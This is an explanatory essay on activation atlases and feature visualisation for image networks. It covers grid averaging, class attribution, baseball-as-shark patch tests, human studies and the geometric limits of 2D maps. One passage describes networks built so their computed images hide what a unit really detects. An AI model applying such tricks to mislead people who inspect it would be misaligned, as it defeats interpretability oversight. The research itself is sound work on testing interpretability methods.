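Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI introduced the technique in March 2019, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They could already compute an image for a single neuron or for each patch of a single photograph. Neither method gave an overview of a layer, because neurons rarely act alone and one photograph causes only a few of the activations a layer can produce. Karpathy's map of photographs did give an overview, but readers had to guess which shared property had placed two photographs close together. Carter and colleagues meant their computed images to show that property directly.

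### Sampling the activations

The researchers took one random patch from each of a million photographs and recorded its activations in mixed4c, a middle layer of InceptionV1. This produced a table with a million rows and 512 columns. They left out patches at the edges, where the image border affects the activations.

Taking one patch per photograph prevents any single photograph from adding hundreds of similar vectors to the map. It also favours whatever covers a large area. An object that fills 2% of a photograph has roughly a 2% chance of being at the centre of the sampled patch, so water and grass contribute many more vectors than small objects do.

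Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors are often enough, but rare activations may need more. If one patch in 20,000 contains a certain unusual texture, a sample of 100,000 vectors includes about 5 examples of it, and a sample of a million includes about 50. The code in *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook for reproducing the atlas, leaves a cell blank if it contains ten or fewer vectors, so the texture could get its own cell only in the larger sample.

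The atlas also reflects what the photographs contain. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but people appear in many of its photographs, so the atlas has a region of them. The computed images in that region have rather uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training data. They suggest that an atlas could therefore help people inspect an unfamiliar dataset. But a concept may be missing from the atlas either because the network doesn't represent it or because the sample contained too few examples of it.

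### From points to cells

The notebook lays out 100,000 vectors from mixed4c using UMAP with cosine distance, 20 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.01. It then scales the layout to fit a square. Points far from the rest would leave most of the square empty, so the code moves them in to the border. The averages for the outermost cells then include these outliers, so an image at the edge of the atlas may mix them with activations that UMAP placed there.

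The code next divides the square into 20 × 20 cells and computes the mean of the original vectors in each:

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

where *h*₁ to *hₙ* are the 512-number vectors whose map positions fall in the cell. The map decides which vectors to average, but the average itself has all 512 coordinates. Finally, the software searches for an image that activates the layer in approximately the direction of this mean. In some versions of the atlas, the size of each image also shows how many vectors its cell contains.

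In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads fill the top left. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals are below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, then beaches and open water. Many kinds of printed text are on the other side, with people above them. Round food, sorted mostly by colour, is between the people and the animals.

Carter and colleagues also made atlases of other layers. The images for early layers show textures and simple patterns, while those for the last layers resemble the classes the network was trained to recognize. In the regions that support the class "cabbage", for instance, the images for the middle layer show leaves that could belong to any plant, and those for the final layer show leaves curled into balls. The layers don't share coordinates, so the researchers had to match regions by eye.

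### What an average can hide

An average of dissimilar activations becomes less representative the more of them there are. Consider *n* activation vectors of length 1, each at right angles to all the others. Their mean has length 1/√*n*, and its cosine similarity with any one of them is

$$\frac{1/n}{1/\sqrt n}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

For 100 vectors, the similarity is only 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees, so the mean is almost perpendicular to every activation it represents.

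InceptionV1 replaces negative outputs with zero, so two of its activation vectors can't have a negative cosine similarity, and the perpendicular case is the worst that a cell can do on average. Most cells should do better, because the layout tends to put similar vectors together. If every pair of vectors in a cell has cosine similarity *c*, the similarity between each vector and the mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

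which is close to √*c* when *n* is large. For 100 vectors, a pairwise similarity of 0.5 gives 0.71, and one of 0.8 gives 0.90.

A researcher can easily check how well the mean represents the activations in a cell of a real atlas by scaling the vectors to length 1 before averaging them. The length of the mean then equals the average cosine similarity between the vectors and the mean. It is near 1 for a uniform cell and near 0.1 for a very mixed one. The notebook does not compute this number, and the pictures cannot replace it because the software can produce a clear image for a mean that resembles none of the activations in the cell.

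Vectors of unequal length cause another problem. UMAP with cosine distance ignores length, but averaging gives longer vectors more weight. If a cell contains only (10, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 to the first vector and 0.0995 to the second. The cell's image will show almost nothing of the shorter vector, even though both count equally in the layout.

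Averaging also makes one of Carter and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. In layer mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate images, both of which support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, mixed5b, a single image contains both, and the researchers say the two ideas seem to be fused into one activation. This is plausible, because later layers take in larger parts of the photograph. But averaging a cell that held some activations for sand and others for water could produce much the same picture. One would have to look at the individual vectors in the cell to tell the two cases apart.

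### Choosing the grid size

Smaller cells contain more similar activations, but fewer of them. With 100,000 vectors and 400 cells, each cell has 250 vectors on average. Halving the width of the cells gives 1,600 cells with an average of about 62 vectors each, so more cells in the sparse parts of the map fall below the minimum of eleven vectors and stay blank.

Carter and colleagues compare choosing the cell size to choosing the bin width of a histogram. Bins that are too wide can merge two peaks into one, and cells that are too large can hide a distinct group of activations in an average. In some of their interactive atlases, the cells become smaller as the reader zooms in, so the reader can check whether an image splits into several different ones.

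The position of the grid lines also affects the images. A line may split a tight cluster between two cells, or a cell may include the edges of two unrelated clusters that lie side by side. Shifting the grid by half a cell and recomputing the images would show which ones depend on where the lines fall.

### Grid cells or clusters?

Activations can be grouped by their original vectors instead of by their positions on a distorted map, most commonly with *k*-means clustering. This method starts with *k* centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The final centres lie close to groups of real activations, whereas the mean of a grid cell may not.

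Instead of the grid, Carter and colleagues tried clustering with *k*-means, spherical *k*-means (which compares angles), and DBSCAN (which finds dense regions). They found the resulting images "subjectively worse and less interpretable" than those from the grid. They also preferred the grid because it keeps related images next to each other and allows zooming, but they left open which method is better.

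Their visual comparison can't show which method represents the activations more faithfully. The *k*-means method is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and their group's mean. A grid with 400 occupied cells is one way to divide the vectors into 400 groups, so the best *k*-means solution must do at least as well by this measure. The software may not find the best solution, but it usually finds a good one. If the grid's images still look better, they must have some other advantage, such as being easier for a person to recognise.

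Both *k*-means and the grid assign every activation to exactly one group, even if its image patch contains both fur and grass. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats *k*-means as an extreme case of rewriting each activation as a combination of entries from a learned list. *k*-means uses one entry per activation, PCA usually uses nearly all of them, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which can add entries but not subtract them, falls in between. PCA can also reconstruct activations with negative values even when the layer never produces them.

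*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares the three methods on five metrics, using the second-to-last layer of three image networks. *K*-means and NMF gave the most stable results, and PCA was highly unstable. This is some evidence for clustering, but the comparison did not include a grid drawn on a UMAP map, so it does not settle the choice Carter and colleagues faced.

### Attributing cells to classes

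The images show what tends to cause an activation, but not how the activation affects the network's answer. To estimate this, Carter and colleagues used the logit of each class, the raw score that the network computes for the class before it converts the scores into probabilities. They defined the attribution of an activation vector *h* to class *c* as

$$A_c(h)=h\cdot\nabla_h\,\text{logit}_c=\sum_k h_k\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_c}{\partial h_k}$$

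The derivative for neuron *k* measures how fast the logit changes when that neuron's output increases slightly. Multiplying it by the neuron's output *hₖ* estimates the neuron's contribution. For example, if *h* = (3, 1, 0) and the derivatives are 0.5, −1 and 2, the attribution is 1.5 − 1 + 0 = 0.5. The third neuron has the largest derivative but contributes nothing because its output is 0.

The researchers computed each vector's attribution to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, averaged the results over the vectors in each cell, and labelled the cell with the class with the highest average. In mixed5b, just before the output, the logits depend linearly on the activations, so the calculation is straightforward. In earlier layers it is only an approximation, because the effect of an activation also depends on the rest of the photograph. If an activation adds 2 to a logit in half of the photographs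 and subtracts 2 in the others, its average attribution is zero. In the earliest layers the attributions are so small that the top class is close to arbitrary.

A cell's label may therefore name something its image doesn't show. Cells that show bare ground carry labels such as "doormat" and "ant", because doormats and ants are often photographed on the ground. Cells that show only water support "starfish" and "sea lion" as well as "seashore".

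A label also shows only the top class. When Carter and colleagues highlighted the parts of layer mixed4d that contribute to "fireboat", they found separate clusters for windows, cranes and water. The cluster for windows supports "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so its label alone would not show that the network also uses it to recognise boats.

### Atlases of a single class

To study one class in more detail, the researchers kept only the activations relevant to it and laid those out again. They used two filters. The first keeps an activation only if its strongest attribution is to the chosen class, which preserves weak background patterns that mainly support that class. The second keeps every activation with a large attribution to the class, even if it supports another class more. This is useful for "snorkel", for example, because activations for fish support that class but may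 support various kinds of fish more strongly.

For these smaller maps, Carter and colleagues generally got better results from t-SNE than from UMAP. They suspected this was because the data were much sparser, but did not test the explanation. In a blog post about the work, Carter showed an atlas for "red fox" with pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds. The atlas for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably because artichokes have purple blossoms.

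To compare two similar classes, the researchers set each activation's horizontal position by the difference between its attributions to the two classes and used t-SNE only for the vertical position. On the plot of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side included an image of something round, shiny and metallic that most strongly supported "steam locomotive". The researchers concluded that the network was using the same activations to detect locomotives and air tanks. On a plot of "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side included an image resembling a baseball. Its red stitching apparently produced much the same activation as a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

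### The patch experiment

These interpretations lead to testable predictions. If baseball stitching counts as evidence for a shark, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to answer "great white shark". In the researchers' example, a small baseball had this effect, and a larger one changed the answer to "baseball".

Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each comparison, including the one from their example, on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class for about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the researchers could choose the most effective corner and patch size for each image. To check that the patches weren't simply covering up the whale, they also compared each one with a patch of random noise.

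Success rates varied widely between patches. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that some patches succeeded up to 93% of the time, while noodles in the corner of a frying-pan photograph made the network answer "wok" 45% of the time. The researchers found the noodles especially interesting because the error has a different cause. Noodles don't look like a wok, but they probably appear with woks more often than with frying pans in the training photographs.

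The experiment is good evidence that the images and attributions reveal something real about InceptionV1, since people used them to predict errors they had not known about. The control could have been stronger, because noise rules out the effect of covering part of the photograph but not the effect of adding any conspicuous object. Photographs of unrelated objects would have been a better comparison. The researchers caution that they tested only one network, that many of the images suggested patches with little or no effect, and that some pairs of classes yielded no working patch. Patches optimised by computer to fool a network are far more reliable.

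The results provide less evidence about the two-dimensional layout. The baseball stood out because of its horizontal position, which came from the attributions, and t-SNE determined only its vertical position. The researchers might have found the same patch from a list of computed images sorted by the difference in attribution.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, later found such patches without a map. They first optimised artificial patches that fooled an ImageNet classifier, then searched 265,457 ordinary images for those that caused the most similar activations, and tested the best candidates. For all nine earlier examples they knew of, including three from the 2019 atlas work, they found ordinary images that produced the same error. In most cases, these images had features similar to those people had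 found by trial and error.

In the automated search, success also depended heavily on the choice of classes. Casper and colleagues tried 50,000 patches on pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse, and 6.9% of them worked on at least half of the photographs. Even among patches cut from real photographs of the target class, only 10.4% worked that often. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles or street signs, the rate fell to one patch in 1,000. The whale and the shark were therefore a favourable case, and the baseball's success there does not imply that it could make the network label an unrelated object, such as a teapot, as a shark.

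### Atlases of newer networks

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and many newer image networks are transformers, which divide an image into tokens and exchange information between them. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made atlases of UNI, a transformer trained on microscope images of human tissue. Instead of picking a random patch from each image, they used the vector for the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. They laid out the vectors from layer 14 of 24 with t-SNE and divided the map into 10 × 10 cells for nine types of bowel tissue and 20 × 20 for various cancers. They closely followed the 2019 method for the averages and attributions.

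The study's main addition was a test in which four pathologists independently named the tissue in each computed image. The researchers measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. For the nine tissue types, kappa was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on images from the atlas, and 0.31 on images that the software had optimised to maximise the score for one class. Labels based on the attributions agreed with the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another.

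Agreement was much lower for some of the cancers. On an atlas of five cancer types, kappa was 0.82 when the pathologists identified broad groups and 0.59 when they named the exact type. On an atlas of eleven types, the figures were 0.37 and 0.11. Gustav and colleagues note that pathologists also disagree more about real images of these cancers, and conclude that the cancers overlap on the atlas because the diseases are similar, not because the visualisation is faulty. Similarity probably explains part of the drop. But the atlas averages the activations in each grid cell, so cancers that share a grid cell are blended into one image, which would lower agreement even if the network distinguished them well. Images computed from single activations would show how much of the drop comes from averaging.

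Other recent projects avoid cell averages by illustrating features from a sparse autoencoder one at a time. *Feature Atlas*, a personal web page, has a tile for each of 12,288 features of DINOv3 ViT-S, a small image transformer from Meta, and clicking a tile shows its nearest neighbours. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes a similar collection for the older DINOv2. Its autoencoder restricts feature directions to weighted averages of real activations, which keeps them close to what the network produces. But the mean of a grid cell is also such an average, as is the mean of 100 perpendicular activation vectors, so the constraint does not guarantee that any single image would activate the network in that direction.

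## Should a place on the map be illustrated by optimisation or by real inputs?

Readers need an illustration to interpret a position on a map. Researchers can either compute an image that produces the activation there (feature visualisation) or retrieve real inputs whose activations lie there. In most controlled experiments, people have learned at least as much from real photographs as from computed images. But those experiments tested single neurons or single features, not the averaged cells of an atlas.

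### Computing an image from an activation

Feature visualisation adjusts an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights using a fixed set of images. The software starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network up to the chosen layer, and scores how well the resulting activation matches the target. The gradient of this score shows how a small change to each part of the image would raise or lower the score. The software uses the gradient to change the image slightly to raise the score, then repeats this many times.

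Let *v* be the target, such as the average activation in a cell, and let *h* be the activation that the current image produces. The usual score is the dot product *h* · *v*, which equals the length of *h* times the length of *v* times the cosine of the angle between them. An image can therefore score well either by producing an activation in the right direction or by producing a very strong activation in a partly wrong one. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity:

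$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}=(h\cdot v)\,\cos(h,v)^{n}$$

Suppose the target for two neurons is (1, 1), and one image produces (10, 0) while another produces (4, 4). The dot products are 10 and 8, so the first image gets the higher usual score, even though it doesn't activate the second neuron. The cosine similarities are about 0.71 and 1. With *n* = 2, each dot product is multiplied by the square of its cosine similarity, which gives scores of 5 and 8, so the second image now scores higher. The targets in an atlas combine hundreds of neurons, and an image that strongly excited only a few of them would not show the combination.

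The length of *v* multiplies every image's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which image scores highest. Two cells whose averages point the same way have the same best image, even if the activations in one are ten times as strong. The score also keeps rising with the length of *h*, so optimisation favours activations stronger than any photograph produces. An atlas image therefore tends to exaggerate the features of its cell rather than show a typical member.

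Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, removed the reward for strength by using cosine similarity alone. They also optimised the image to produce the target at every position in the layer, because images that matched it at only one position were harder to interpret.

### Keeping the image recognisable

If the software can change every pixel freely, the result usually looks like noise, because networks respond strongly to many fine patterns that mean nothing to a person, and following the gradient produces them. The main remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. Fine patterns that depend on the exact position of every pixel then stop raising the score, while large shapes such as an ear still raise it. Dey and colleagues also represented the image as a sum of waves instead of as separate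 pixels, with coarse and fine waves scaled to the same energy. When they went back to pixels, the images again resembled noise.

Carter and colleagues used random transformations too. They found that rescaling the activation space to make it less stretched (whitening) could also improve the images, though they did not fully understand why.

These restraints make the images easier to read but also influence what they show. If a neuron responds to a fine texture that people can't recognise, the restraints may replace it with something more familiar. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, point out that most of the design choices and settings behind them come from work on InceptionV1, the network in the 2019 atlas. They had to develop a procedure for choosing the most important settings before they could compare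 other models fairly.

### Choosing which real inputs to show

Retrieving real inputs avoids these problems, but the researcher has to choose a few from what may be thousands, and the rule for choosing them can change what the cell appears to contain.

One option is to show the inputs nearest to the cell's average, but this can make a mixed cell look uniform. Suppose a cell contains 60 patches of fur and 40 of grass, and each kind forms a tight cluster. The average lies 40% of the way from the fur cluster to the grass cluster, so every fur patch is closer to it than any grass patch. The nine nearest patches would all show fur, whereas nine patches chosen at random would all show fur only about 1% of the time.

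Random members give a fairer picture of the variety in a cell, but a small sample can miss small groups. If 10% of the patches in a large cell show something unusual, nine random patches will include none of them 39% of the time. With 25 patches, the figure falls to 7%.

Researchers usually illustrate a single feature with the inputs that activate it most strongly. These inputs show the feature at its clearest, but they may suggest a narrower meaning than it has at lower activations. Choosing examples from several levels of activation would correct this.

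Retrieval always returns an example, even if no real activation is close to the target. A map can show how close each example is by printing its cosine similarity to the target. If the patch nearest to a cell's average has a similarity of only 0.4, the reader knows that the average represents none of the activations well.

The main drawback of photographs is that they contain more than the network responded to. Cropping a photograph to the relevant patch helps, but it doesn't separate things that usually occur together. If a neuron detects dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it strongly will mostly show dogs' faces, and a reader can't tell whether the eye or the face matters. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that a computed image can separate the two, because optimisation doesn't favour drawing a face if only the eye raises the neuron's activation.

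### What people learn from each kind of image

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well each kind of image helps people predict a network's behaviour. The study used InceptionV1 and treated the outputs of one neuron over the whole image as a single unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it as little as possible, then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

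The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with computed images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as in an atlas cell, accuracy was about 65% with a computed image and 73% with a photograph.

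This task may favour photographs, because the participants also had to judge photographs. The researchers reply that the method is meant to explain how a network responds to real images. The test was also easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested computed images on a task better suited to their supposed advantage. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of it, each with a square covered in a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to the eye and not the face should do well.

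Participants were right about 67% of the time with computed images. They scored 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of the two, or with photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. Without any example images they were right 60% of the time, and always choosing the version in which the main object stayed visible would have scored 63%. Computed images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, and the experiment gave no evidence that they isolate causes better. The task limits how much any images could help, because a large square often covers more than the part that matters.

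The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues extended the original two-photograph task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed the quality checks. Photographs helped more than computed images in every network where the researchers tried both. Computed images helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial patterns than for its ordinary version, but photographs still helped far more.

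The researchers made the task harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still unusually strong. Accuracy fell close to chance with computed images and also dropped sharply with photographs. A possible explanation is that the moderately strong photographs activate the unit for different reasons, but the activations tapered off smoothly and showed no separate peak at the top. People seem to learn surprisingly little about a unit's ordinary behaviour from its strongest examples, whether real or computed.

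Even the higher scores partly reflect a flaw in the task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the range, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. But this cannot be the only reason photographs did better in the first study, because they also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed no weakly activating examples.

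Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two new ones. Participants saw a computed image and nine photographs with heatmaps of where a feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. Because everyone saw both kinds of image, the results don't show which helped more. Confidence was also a poor guide to understanding. Of the six networks tested, participants were most confident describing the features of DINOv2, but it ranked last for the accuracy of their clicks and the agreement between their descriptions. An atlas reader may likewise find it easy to name what an image shows and still be wrong.

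Newer optimisation methods do better than older ones. *Sparks of Explainability* describes an experiment in which 174 people did a version of the covered-photograph task for units in the output layer. They chose correctly more often with images from a method called MACO than with images from the older method that Borowski and colleagues had tested. *VITAL* (2025) reports a study in which 58 people gave high ratings to its method's images far more often than to images from other optimisation methods. Neither study shows that computed images now help more than photographs.

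It is unclear how far these findings apply to atlas cells. An average over similar activations could be easier to understand than a single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things, but an average over dissimilar activations could be harder. The pathologists who named tissues in the atlas by Gustav and colleagues agreed more on real images than on atlas images. This is consistent with the other studies, but people can agree on what an image shows without being able to predict what the network will do. A direct test would show people either the computed image for a cell or a few of its patches, and ask them which of two new patches belongs to that cell.

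### Can a computed image be false?

A computed image may also be clear and convincing yet have nothing to do with how the network handles photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens. One unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its computed image showed a doughnut. They had added a small classifier that could tell photographs from images under optimisation with 99.49% accuracy. It passed on the signal of a feather detector for photographs and that of a doughnut detector for anything else. Altering every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

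Another version needed no classifier. Computed images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added a computation that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In a different network, ResNet-50, this made the computed images for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few people would have both the access and the motive to do this, so they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. For each class, they ran the computed image through the network and compared its activations at every layer with those of real photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in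 the last third. The computed image for "cat" therefore produces the same output as a photograph of a cat, but through mostly different activations.

This result is a serious concern for images of whole classes, but it applies less directly to an atlas of a middle layer, because fewer layers lie between the image and the target. Anyone making an atlas can run the same check by feeding each computed image back into the network and comparing its activations in earlier layers with those of the real patches in the cell.

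Geirhos and colleagues also proved that computed images cannot, in general, guarantee accurate predictions of a unit's activation for other inputs. A perfect optimiser would find the inputs that activate a unit most and least. If the activations at those two inputs are 1 and 0, the activation for any other input could be anything in between. Without further knowledge of the unit, the best guaranteed prediction is 0.5, which could be wrong by up to 0.5. The proof covers neural networks in general, and even units whose output rises steadily with each pixel.

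The theorem concerns the worst case. Computed images can still be useful, and people in the experiments predicted better than chance with them. The same argument applies to retrieval if the researcher shows only the strongest real examples, because these don't show what happens in the rest of the range. Random members of a cell do not have this weakness. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using computed images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always showing real inputs as well. They warn that someone with access to a network can also manipulate which real inputs appear.

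### Why real examples can mislead as well

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that retrieved examples can suggest different meanings for the same neuron depending on which dataset they come from. They ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and recorded a vector of 768 numbers for each. They then found the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly.

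Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern, but the conclusion would have depended on the dataset. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

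They also repeated the procedure with random directions in activation space. Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of those made of random sentences. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction to represent something.

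Sentences from the four datasets occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. A dataset's most extreme sentences in any direction are often near one another, so they tend to share a topic even if the direction does not represent that topic. Another dataset's most extreme sentences in the same direction may share a different topic.

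Some directions did have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. Retrieving examples from a second, quite different dataset is therefore one of the most useful checks on a map. If the theme of a region's examples changes, it reflects the dataset as well as the network.

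### Text and machine-written labels

Maps of language models mostly use retrieved passages because text is hard to optimise. Software can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a word by a small amount. It can adjust the vectors that represent the words, but the result usually falls between real words, and replacing it with the nearest word may change the activation a lot. Trying every possible text is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ passages of ten tokens. Researchers have developed ways to generate text that strongly activates a neuron, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note, but real passages are easy to find and make sense.

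Text passages also take longer to take in than photographs, and a reader can't go through 16 of them for each of tens of thousands of features. Many researchers, including Marcílio-Jr and Eler, therefore have another language model describe what the passages that activate a feature most strongly have in common. The description serves as a label that readers can search for on a map.

If the examples are misleading, a label based on them will be too. A model that saw only the Quora sentences for neuron 221 would probably write "questions about song lyrics", and one that saw only the novels might write "taking out an object". A reader who sees only the label also can't tell whether it fits all 16 passages or nine of them. Since people found patterns for most random directions, a fluent label from a model asked to find a pattern should not count as evidence that the feature has a clear meaning.

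On a map that places features by label similarity, like Marcílio-Jr and Eler's, a mistaken label also puts the feature in the wrong place, among neighbours that make the label look correct.

A researcher can check a label in several ways. The labelling model can also be given passages that activate the feature weakly or not at all, which makes it less likely to write too broad a description. The researcher can have the model write labels from two separate samples of passages and see whether they agree, much as Colin and colleagues compared descriptions by different people. The most demanding check is to give another person or model only the label and ask which new passages will activate the feature. If the predictions are no better than chance, the label should not be on the map.

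### Showing both

A computed image is most useful for suggesting which property the activations in a cell share, including properties that no single photograph shows on its own. For example, the baseball stitching on the shark side of the 2019 atlas led people to a testable prediction. But the image doesn't show how strong the activations are, how much they vary, or whether any real input comes close. Random patches from the cell show the variation, but the reader has to work out what they have in common.

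An interactive map can show the computed image first and a random sample of patches after one click. Offering both is unlikely to make readers much better at predicting the network, since mixing the two kinds of image gave no advantage in the 2021 experiment. But it lets readers notice when the two disagree. If the computed image shows fur and half of the patches show grass, the image is not a fair summary of the cell.

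## What can no two-dimensional map preserve?

Improving the illustration shown at a position on the map does not correct the position itself, and some errors in position are unavoidable with any projection method. The simplest examples involve only a few points.

### Points that are all equally far apart

The four activation vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), each with a different active neuron, are all √2 apart. In the plane, three points can be equally far apart if they form an equilateral triangle. The only point equally far from all three corners is the centre, but its distance from each corner is about 0.58 times the side length. So no flat map can keep all four vectors equally far apart.

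The best flat map of four equidistant points is a square. Its diagonals are √2 ≈ 1.41 times as long as its sides, so the map shows some equal distances as 41% longer than others. No other arrangement does better, because any four points in the plane include three that form an angle of at least 90°. If the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, its angles add up to 360°, so at least one is 90° or more. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360°, so at least one is 120° or more. When sides *a* and *b* of a triangle meet at an angle of at least 90°, the opposite side *c* satisfies *c*² ≥ *a*² + *b*², so *c* is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of *a* and *b*.

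The distortion grows with the number of points. A space of *d* dimensions has room for *d* + 1 equidistant points, so a layer of 512 neurons can have 513 equidistant activations. Suppose the shortest distance between any two of *n* points on a map is 1 and the longest is *D*. Discs of radius ½ around the points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a disc of radius *D* + ½ around any one of the points. Comparing the areas gives

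$$\frac n4\le\Big(D+\frac12\Big)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\ge\frac{\sqrt n-1}{2}$$

For 513 points, *D* is at least 10.8. Any map of them must therefore place some pair more than ten times as far apart as another, unless it puts all the points at the same position, as the best t-SNE layout does.

Exactly equidistant activations are unlikely, but nearly equidistant ones are easy to find in high dimensions. If two vectors of length 1 point in random directions in 512 dimensions, the distance between them is between 1.35 and 1.48 about 95% of the time.

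### A point with six separate neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP aim to keep neighbours rather than distances, which is a less demanding goal, but the plane can fail there too. Take the zero vector and six vectors that each have a different neuron at 1 and the rest at 0. Each of the six is 1 away from the zero vector and √2 away from the other five. If vectors less than 1.2 apart count as neighbours, the zero vector has six neighbours, and no two of those are neighbours of each other.

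Suppose a map shows this correctly, with some threshold *r* below which two points count as neighbours. Draw a line from the central point to each of its six neighbours. The angles between successive lines add up to 360°, so at least two lines are no more than 60° apart. Let the points at their ends be at distances *a* and *b* from the centre, with *a* ≥ *b*. By the law of cosines, the distance *c* between them satisfies

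$$c^2\le a^2+b^2-ab=a^2-b(a-b)\le a^2$$

Since *a* is less than *r*, *c* is also less than *r*, and the map wrongly shows the two points as neighbours. Five neighbours do fit, because if they are 72° apart on a circle around the centre, adjacent ones are 1.18 times as far from each other as from the centre.

The same proof works without a threshold. The zero vector is the nearest neighbour of all six other points in the original space, but a point in the plane can be the single nearest neighbour of at most five others. A central activation can therefore be the nearest neighbour of more activations than any flat map can show. For example, an activation for plain grass might be the nearest neighbour of those for grass with a dog, grass with a ball, grass with a fence and several others.

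With six neighbours the error can be very small, because adjacent corners of a regular hexagon are exactly as far from each other as from the centre. With more neighbours, the error becomes serious. If a point has 100 neighbours, none of them neighbours of each other, the same area comparison as before shows that at least two of them must be less than 0.23 times the threshold apart on the map.

### Why continuous maps must overlap

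A projection is continuous if a small enough change in an activation never makes its position on the map jump. PCA is one example. *Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections* (Lui, Huang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a classical theorem of topology, which implies that if activations fill a region of three or more dimensions, any continuous map to the plane puts at least two different activations at the same position.

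Flattening a circle onto a line puts different points in the same place. Two arcs connect the point that lands furthest left to the point that lands furthest right, and each arc must pass through every position in between, so at least two points land on each of those positions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, flattening a sphere onto a plane puts at least one pair of exactly opposite points in the same place. So if the activations fill a three-dimensional ball, two of them that are as far apart as the ball allows have the same position on the map.

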